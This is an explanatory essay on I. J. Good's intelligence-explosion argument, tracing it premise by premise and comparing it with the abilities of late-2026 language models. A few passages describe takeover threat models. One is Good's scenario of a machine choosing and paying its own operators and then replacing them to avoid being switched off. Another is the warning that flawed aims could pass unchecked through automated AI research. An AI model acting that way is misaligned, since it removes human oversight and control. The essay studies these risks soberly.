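# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and why current language models do not yet show it

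## Good's 1965 paper and the language models it is now applied to

In an intelligence explosion, successive generations of machines each design a better successor, until they leave human intelligence far behind. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its best-known wording in a 1965 paper about how to build a machine that out-thinks every person. People now apply the idea to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models already do part of the work of building their successors. People disagree about whether this is the loop Good had in mind, the beginning of it, or something weaker. Reading Good's own text makes the dispute easier to follow, partly because his most quoted line often appears without its second half.

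### A codebreaker's speculation

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a Londoner, the son of a watchmaker from Russian Poland. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers. He first worked under Alan Turing in Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma machine. In 1943 he moved to Max Newman's section, which came to use Colossus, an early electronic computer, against a teleprinter cipher. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists him as main statistician under both men. Good told the statistician David Banks in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) that he and Turing also talked about machine intelligence and automatic chess.

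Statisticians know Good as an early Bayesian, someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. According to Cox's biographical entry, *Good, Irving John* (2013), his colleagues respected the work as original but found it too far from the mainstream to absorb, though many of the ideas had become widely accepted ten or twenty years later. After the war he helped with one of the first stored-program computers at Manchester, then spent eleven years in British signals intelligence. He moved to Virginia in 1967 and stayed there for the rest of his life.

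Good's idea of an intelligence explosion grew out of a short consultancy for IBM, which asked him in the winter of 1958–59 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Nearly all of it concerns neurons, but on the last page he supposes that someone has built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and sets it to designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. He expected that people would no longer need to work, and that the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

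Good came back to the subject in talks at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He wrote a first draft of the paper in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it in 1965 in volume 6 of the yearbook *Advances in Computers*. In the interview with Banks, he said the paper was provoked by the Perceptron and by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how groups of neurons might store what an animal learns.

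Others had described similar ideas before Good. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann on a critical level of complexity. Automata below that level can build only simpler automata, but each one above it can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive." Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Good added a very short argument for why the process would start.

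### The passage

Good makes the argument in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." That is a very high bar, and exactly how much it requires is open to interpretation.

The key step in Good's argument is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpasses everyone at all such activities would therefore surpass everyone at design, and so it "could design even better machines." Good doesn't explain here how the machine would design them, how long each generation would take or what resources it would need. He concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He writes "unquestionably" even though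 the paper's title includes the word "Speculations," and whether his premises justify that certainty is a separate question.

In the third sentence, Good concludes that once people have built such a machine, they can leave all further inventing to it. He calls it "the last invention that man need ever make," but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Grammatically, this condition applies to the claim about the last invention and not to the claim about the explosion, so the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile. Docility determines whether people can safely stop inventing. Under Good's wording, the designers would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than knowing beforehand. A machine that is not docile might offer no advice, or bad advice. Good does not explain in the passage how to make a machine docile in the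 first place, and the nearest he had come to an answer was the remark about aims in the 1959 lecture.

Yet people often quote the sentence without its condition. The quotation page at organism.earth ends it after "ever make." In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers on the subject almost always drop the condition. The shortened version leaves out a large requirement that must be met for Good's promise to hold.

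Good then answers two objections. The first comes from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The second comes from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method." Good agrees that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money, but he thinks it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice as much. He thinks Bowden's remark shows that very intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

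### What else Good claimed

The paper opens with a far more sweeping claim than its famous sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gives little support for it. He writes that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that such machines might solve the problems made by "microbes and men" as well as the ones they cause themselves. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggests valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes," "although the sign is uncertain." He acknowledges, a page or two after the confident opening, that the human race might instead become redundant.

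Good was wrong about the timing. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. In the 1959 lecture he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His mistake about timing doesn't weaken the three-sentence argument, because that argument doesn't include a date.

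His guesses about design have aged much better. He believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and would need great facility with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Its makers would not have to solve the theory of meaning first, because the network would learn meaning from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. On their own, these lines could be read as a loose description of a language model, but today's models don't use the tiny radio transmitters Good proposed for linking artificial neurons, or the "subassembly" theory that fills much of his paper, in which overlapping groups of neurons carry memory and meaning.

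All this applied only to the first ultraintelligent machine. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design every later one, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would come from people and computers working very closely together, and he thought that by about 1980 such feats would attract large grants. His description of this partnership fits an AI laboratory in 2026 fairly well, since staff and models share the research there. Good placed the partnership before the explosion and did not consider whether the improvements it produced could speed up further improvement.

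Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind about survival. In 1998 Good wrote a biographical note, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In the lines Barrat quotes, Good recalls the paper's opening sentence about survival as a product of the Cold War and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat's is the only account of this note, and his chapter has small errors elsewhere (he puts Good in "Hut 18"), but he quotes the document directly, and the view is consistent with what Good published earlier.

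The extermination of humanity was one of the two outcomes in the 1959 lecture. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) called for an association to deal with the machine's dangers. In the same paper, as Muehlhauser quotes it, he explained why being ready to switch the machine off would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear for their jobs, and then replace them with robots. Barrat therefore overstates the change when he calls the 1998 note a "U-turn," since Good had long held both views and the balance between them shifted.

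### Language models, in brief

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly simple program that uses them. The weights determine how strongly each artificial neuron acts on others, and they hold whatever the model has learned.

The weights get their values mainly from pretraining. A training program goes through an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. With logarithms to base 2, a word that the model rated at one chance in eight gives a loss of three bits, and a word it was certain of gives a loss of zero. Good's 1965 paper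 mentions the same expression as a measure of the information in a statement. Starting from an idea of Turing's, Good had also worked out how to estimate the chance that the next word in a sample will be one that has not yet appeared.

Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and a person or another program scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers increasingly seek gains in ability from refinements after pretraining, according to the International AI Safety Report, as reported in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

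After training, a laboratory normally freezes the model's weights and puts it to use. The context still changes from one use to the next. Context is the text the model can take in while it produces an answer, such as the conversation so far, a document, or a set of instructions. A chat model is the form of language model the public uses, and it answers messages with its weights fixed.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It issues a command, the result goes into its context, and it issues the next command based on that result. The scaffold is the program around the model that provides its tools, memory and instructions. Since agents can write and run code, a laboratory can use them for its own research, including research on the next model. This work draws on research compute, the computing power that the laboratory uses for experiments and training runs, and adding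 more agents does not increase it.

### Why people fear an explosion

In September 2026, a large group of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that years of AI progress could happen in months or less. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that one of their scenarios fits a year of advances into weeks. The researchers consider an explosion far from certain and list obstacles that could prevent it, such as limits on computing power and time-consuming training runs, but they fear what would follow if it happened.

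Much of that fear is about having too little time to respond. Suppose a laboratory takes three months to notice, understand and correct a dangerous fault in a model. The systems in use would normally advance by three months' progress in that time, but if a year's advances took four weeks, they would advance by more than three years' worth. Governments are slower than laboratories, and GovAI expects AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and mass loss of jobs to arrive faster than society could adapt to them. A modest lead over rivals could also become decisive, and even the prospect of that might provoke a conflict between states.

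Large jumps between models are dangerous even when there is time to spare. Developers predict how the next model will behave partly from tests on the last one, and those tests become less reliable the more the two models differ. Good had a similar worry in 1959. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size," so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. It is reassuring that language models have not fit his guess so far, since people found them useful when they were still far from meeting his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion could still cause such a jump later.

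Flaws can also pass from one generation of models to the next. A model that helps to build its successor may write training examples, grade attempts, or design the tests that decide whether the successor is safe. If it has a blind spot or a wrong aim, it can pass the flaw on through this work, and its tests may miss the flaw for the same reason. Small error rates add up over many generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of handing on the right aim intact, and nobody outside the loop corrected failures, the aim would have about a 60% chance of surviving fifty generations. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate, but they show why human oversight matters so much here. GovAI warns that people may have little or no oversight of automated research. Good's condition is that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile. It does not mention the later machines,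 which by his own account are all designed by machines.

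## What counts as an ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever," but he did not specify how large the margin must be, which activities count as intellectual, or whether the machine must outperform people individually or working together. The rest of his argument depends on this definition, and several of these gaps now make it unclear how the definition applies to language models.

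### Far, all and any

The words "all" and "any" in Good's definition set a standard that no human being could meet. The machine must be far better than the world's best person at each intellectual activity, and that person may differ from one activity to the next. It must far surpass the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry. A machine with a better overall record than anyone alive would still fail if a specialist could beat it at one activity.

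Good's definition requires the machine to "far" surpass humans but does not say by how much. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, quotes two levels that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010. AI+ is AI of greater than human intelligence, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's machine is clearly above the threshold for AI+, but his definition does not require it to reach AI++.

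Good's phrase "far surpass all" is most sensibly read as requiring the machine to match the best humans on tasks that people can do perfectly, and to do far better than them on all others. The literal requirement is impossible to meet, because a careful person can count four mugs correctly every time, and a machine could only do better by being faster.

Good never listed the intellectual activities he meant, but we can infer some from the rest of his paper. He expected the machine to translate languages and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry at high speed. He also defined reasoning as logic plus probability and described perception as estimating probabilities, so seeing and hearing probably count. He thought the machine would be easier to teach if it were "somewhat of a robot," but he left this out of the definition, so physical skill probably doesn't count.

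### Nearby ideas

Human-level general AI, usually called AGI, is a lower bar because it would only have to match people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is much closer to what Good meant. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that greatly outdoes the best human brains "in practically every field," including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This is slightly looser than Good's definition, which says "all" and so allows no exceptions. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. By his 2014 book, he allowed for a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller minds, provided that it vastly outperformed every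 group that exists today.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge described the "singularity" as the point where our models of the future stop working because intelligence greater than ours drives progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: superintelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. A singularity in Vinge's sense could therefore happen without an ultraintelligent machine.

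### Recursive self-improvement

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" so loosely that they can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether the process is happening there. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it for a "seed AI," a program designed to understand and modify itself. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase spread across social media in 2026 after Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's code its model Claude writes.

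Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the current uses of the term in a 2026 note. All of the uses involve AI capability feeding back into the making of better AI. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that capability takes less and less time to double. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help.

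Suppose a laboratory's staff use a model to write code and finish the next model 10% sooner. Karpathy's sense covers this case. Lambert's covers it only if the gains grow from round to round, and Favaro and Clark's doesn't cover it, because people are still doing part of the work. Full autonomy and fast growth can also occur without each other. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and then progress more slowly than before, or speed up dramatically with people still in charge. In June 2026, the month of the paper with Favaro, Clark separately described two senses, a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound.

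The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In the "easy" version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the "hard" version, a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. Good's argument requires only the easy version, since his machine designs other machines. He discussed self-modification only to answer an objection.

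METR researchers and their coauthors used the term in the title of their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but gave it no technical meaning. They asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration." The philosopher Toby Ord defined the term in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but as broadly as possible. His definition includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. This is probably the most practical choice, because it leaves the strength of the feedback and the share of human work as things to measure. Under this definition, however, the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is rather weak, since it had already begun by 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks.

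### Chess, theorems and coffee mugs

A chess engine far surpasses every person at chess but can do nothing else, so it does not meet the "all" in Good's definition. Good liked chess programs because they shed light on machine intelligence, but he worried about machines that won by memory. A program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory," he wrote. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 different starting positions and makes memorised openings useless without changing the principles of chess. The same concern applies to other activities, where a machine surpasses people only if it keeps its advantage when the details change.

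Language models in late 2026 are harder to classify, since they are extremely good at some things and surprisingly poor at others. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found by working with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checkers.

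Alpöge guided Claude for months, although the account quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) is that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." OpenAI's models needed much less help with the 377 mathematical results that the company released in October, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Models have therefore begun to prove theorems that the cleverest people had failed to prove, but it is less clear that they surpass people at explaining mathematics. Nobody has read the Riemann proof through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

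Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the result was the beginning of superintelligence. Current language models still fall well short of Good's definition, and some of the clearest evidence comes from pictures.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave language models a test somewhat like Good's shuffled chess. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and made variants of each by changing names, order or layout. The final test has 136 questions in four versions each, and 18 models answered every version six times. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times over, the top five models succeeded on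 an average of 85.8% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 73.7%. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, much like a chess player using a memorized opening on a shuffled board.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and logical ones.

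Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models made fewer mistakes than a typical person. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of four raters had solved, which makes models look worse and people look better than they would on a random sample. But Good compares the machine with the best person, who could presumably get nearly everything right by looking carefully. GPT-6.2 Astra probably can't do the same by trying again. It got 97.9% of the prompts right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so most of its remaining errors recur on every try.

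Harder visual tests show much larger gaps. *ActiveVision*, the test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), makes the viewer scan an image or trace a path through it, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Those results are from July, and newer models may do much better. But in November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra, and the best score by any model was 50.0% for visual reasoning and 45.3% for recognising text content. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual questions to perception, 41% to inferring what the image doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

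Current models therefore fail the "all" part of Good's definition, regardless of whether they meet the "far" part. Counting mugs arguably isn't an intellectual activity, since a blind mathematician is no less clever for being unable to do it. Reading a diagram or a graph is harder to dismiss because it is part of ordinary scientific work. The weakness may still matter little to an intelligence explosion, since designing AI mostly involves text, code and mathematics.

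### Faster minds and more of them

A person of average ability whose mind ran a thousand times faster would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. Whether that person would surpass the best physicist depends on the time allowed, which Good doesn't specify. Speed gives no advantage if both can take as long as they like, but if both have a month, the fast thinker gets 83 years of thought, enough to learn several fields and check their work many times.

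Vinge called an average human mind running at much higher speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The comparison is a little unfair because average people can learn from books and dogs cannot. But some discoveries may need an idea that an average mind would never have. If so, the fast mind fails Good's definition, though it could still do an enormous amount of engineering.

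A million copies of one good engineer more clearly fall short of ultraintelligence, because no copy is cleverer than the original. Ord calls growth in the amount of AI work a "labour explosion" and distinguishes it from growth in intelligence. Bostrom's concept of collective superintelligence would allow the whole million to be treated as a single machine, but adding copies helps only with work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once are only a bit quicker than one. The copies would also have the same gaps in knowledge, whereas much of a human team's strength comes from its members knowing different things.

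In the discussion under the guide, one commenter estimated that the number of scientists grew by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while significant advances per scientist fell by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The estimate is informal, but whether or not the replies are right, it should make us wary of assuming that a million engineers would make a million times the progress.

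People who model an intelligence explosion often consider how fast and how numerous AI systems are, but not whether they are more brilliant than people. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, whose definition Cunningham quotes, imagine AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster. That would provide 900 times as much research labour, even if none of the work were better than that of the existing staff.

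### Good asked for more than he needed

Good's argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. A machine that far surpassed everyone at designing AI but was very bad at poetry, law and jokes wouldn't be ultraintelligent by his definition. It could still design a better machine, which is the step that matters most to Good, and a later generation might acquire the missing abilities.

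Forecasters have mostly moved to this narrower target. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. It reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which is nearly Good's definition. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives after the superhuman AI researcher.

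A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower target than an ultraintelligent machine, but it would still need a broad range of skills. AI researchers write code and prove theorems, but they also choose which experiments to run with limited computing power, notice when a result looks wrong, and persuade colleagues to drop a bad idea. A model that excels at mathematics may lack some of these skills, so proving famous theorems is only partial evidence that a superhuman AI researcher is near.

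### One designer against a laboratory

In another way, Good's definition requires too little. It compares the machine with "any man," but no one person builds a frontier language model. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new computer chip already took about 400 engineers. The companies that build today's leading models employ thousands of people and depend on chipmakers that employ many more.

A machine that did as much good design work as ten of the world's best researchers would far surpass any individual. But a laboratory with the equivalent of a thousand such researchers would do about a hundred times as much work, so the machine, competing alone, would probably produce a worse design. A machine could therefore pass Good's test at design and still be unable to produce a better successor by itself.

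The best reply is that software can be copied. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be exceedingly expensive and did not discuss running many of them. A laboratory that has trained a language model can run as many copies as its chips allow. If one copy beats the best person in each role, a few thousand copies could fill every role at once. The reply works only if the laboratory has enough chips and the copies can coordinate and cover different specialties. A December 2025 update by the *AI 2027* forecasters added much of this to their definition of a superhuman AI researcher. The system now had to work 30 times faster than the best human, run as 30 times more agents, and have expertise diverse enough to match other top researchers with complementary skills.

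The researcher Ajeya Cotra avoids the comparison with individuals by asking what would happen to a whole sector if all its people left. In her scheme, quoted by Cunningham, AI reaches "adequacy" when it can barely keep producing output without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when productivity would rise if the people left. Supremacy in AI research would answer the objection about laboratories, because the machines would outperform the whole organisation. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor unaided. If they were right, AI had not yet reached even adequacy in AI research, although models were already doing much of the work alongside people.

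## Good's argument, premise by premise

Good gets from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine to the intelligence explosion in one sentence, and he skips several premises on the way. Written out in full, the argument needs six:

1. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
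4. Its successor can do the same, and so can every later machine.
5. The gains do not shrink so fast that they add up to little.
6. Nothing stops the machines from making their successors.

Good states that designing machines is an intellectual activity and that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He takes for granted that those machines would design better ones in turn. He never discusses how large each improvement would be, although an "explosion" depends on it.

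Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilds the argument more carefully. He adds a level below AI+ and AI++, called simply "AI," for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so his version allows for a much slower process than most people imagine. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every premise, which makes his conclusion conditional, whereas Good presented his as unquestionable. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

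### Someone will build the machine

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine whose parts interact according to physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

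The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. That possibility does not affect this question, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and designing a better machine counts as behaviour whether or not the designer is conscious.

Good linked human-level AI to ultraintelligence by guessing that the second would cost about twice as much as the first. Chalmers makes the link better with the idea of an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run the training for longer, and they have done both with language models for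 years. This step doesn't require the machine to improve itself, because people make the improvements.

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks, thinks the idea of such a machine is confused. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion," passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

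Chollet holds that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence suited to a particular body, upbringing and set of problems. He asks whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

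The theorem is true, but it counts worlds without any patterns, and ours has patterns. MIRI's reply illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. That is one half before any flips, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would be useless, because even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip. In a world of biased coins, the rule's predictions approach the coin's bias, whatever it is. A person can learn the bias too, and can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which the rule can't detect. In this sense a person is more general than the rule, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine could not be more general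 than a person.

A weaker form of Chollet's point about environments still holds, because any mind needs experience to learn from. Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that it needs much. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. But Go is a favourable case, because a computer can play an enormous number of games quickly and each one has a clear winner. To find out whether a new design for a language model works, a laboratory has to train one, which takes time and computing power. The environment can therefore limit how quickly a machine becomes more intelligent, even though it may not limit how intelligent the machine can become.

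### Designing machines is an intellectual activity

Critics accept that design takes thought but question how much thought contributes, since a better machine also needs chips, electricity and experiments. Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If he is right, a far better thinker would make little difference to AI design.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, but who can't do new experiments in physics or biology, only work on computers. He guesses that AI might progress 50 times faster, because the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. That would waste 95% of the extra thinking speed, but Chollet's claim implies almost no speed-up at all, which is very hard to believe.

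A second doubt is that greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at design. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, observes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but were much worse at designing intelligent systems. Good avoids the problem by defining his machine as one that surpasses everyone at both. Chalmers avoids it by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument works for any "self-amplifying" capacity, such as programming ability, where having more of the capacity brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it.

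This strengthens the argument but narrows its conclusion. Machines could become much better at programming while barely improving at science or diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make the explosion interesting, partly because a machine that is very good at designing systems could design others with the missing abilities.

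### The machine can design something better than itself

Good writes that the machine "could design even better machines," but he doesn't specify what they would be better than. He has established only that the machine designs better than people do, which doesn't show that it can design a machine better than itself.

Suppose we could measure machines on a scale of ability, and the best machine people can design scores 100. An ultraintelligent machine, being a better designer, can produce one that scores 105. But if the ultraintelligent machine itself scores 120, it has beaten every human designer and still made something worse than itself, so there would be no explosion.

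Chalmers closes the gap with a short step that Good left out. If people designed the first machine, it cannot be better than the best machine people can design, so it scores at most 100. The machine that scores 105 is therefore better than its designer.

Good's argument works only if the machine is a better designer than everyone who helped to make it, taken together. For a language model, that means a whole company and the earlier models its staff used. A machine could far surpass any single person, as Good's phrase "any man" requires, and still fall short of this. The argument can also fail if a laboratory produces an unusually good model by luck, because neither the staff nor the model may know how to do as well again.

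Chollet objects that the maker of superhuman AI will be civilisation as a whole, working over a long time with the help of books, computers and the internet. He argues that a single AI could therefore no more develop one greater than itself than a single person could. MIRI replies that this is false as a general rule. Civilisation spent centuries on chess and Go, and single programs overtook it at both. Even one person can do surprisingly well against a crowd. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters.

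These examples refute the rule but show little about AI laboratories. Thousands of people cannot usefully share the work of choosing one chess move, but building a language model involves many jobs that people do in parallel. The earlier answer, that copies of the machine could fill all those jobs, is more convincing.

### The step repeats

Chalmers treats the repetition as a mathematical induction. If AI₀ is the people who build the first machine and AI₁ is the machine, then AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount, δ. He then assumes that a designer at least δ more intelligent than the previous one can create a system at least δ more intelligent than the previous designer could. AI₁ can therefore create AI₂, which can create AI₃, and so on.

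The chain would break if there were a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level. Physics probably imposes a ceiling somewhere, but it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had recently brought us to just below it. The chain could also get stuck on a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because there are so many ways to vary a design and because a designer, unlike evolution, can go straight to a promising design that is very different from the current one.

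Another difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Suppose three generations of machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some test. On that scale the gains are growing rapidly. If we take the base-10 logarithm of each score, the scores become 1, 2 and 3, and the gains are constant. Chalmers admits that for almost any scale on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. We therefore have to choose a scale that tracks something we care about, such as how quickly a machine can do useful research.

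The argument requires only a finite number of steps. If a machine a hundred times as capable as the first human designers would count as superintelligent, and each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough.

### The gains do not shrink too fast

Even if each machine is better than the one before, the total improvement could still be small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the last machine is never more than about 21% better than the starting point.

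To rule this out, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered the 26 contributions to a journal symposium on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on this thesis.

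His own support for it is thin. He suggests that even a 10% improvement would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and he cites Turing as an example. He writes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it shows little about the fortieth generation of machines. Thorstad also doubts that the difference was small, since designing a computer is good evidence that Turing was a vastly better designer than most people. Both criticisms seem logically right to me, and the thesis needs much better evidence.

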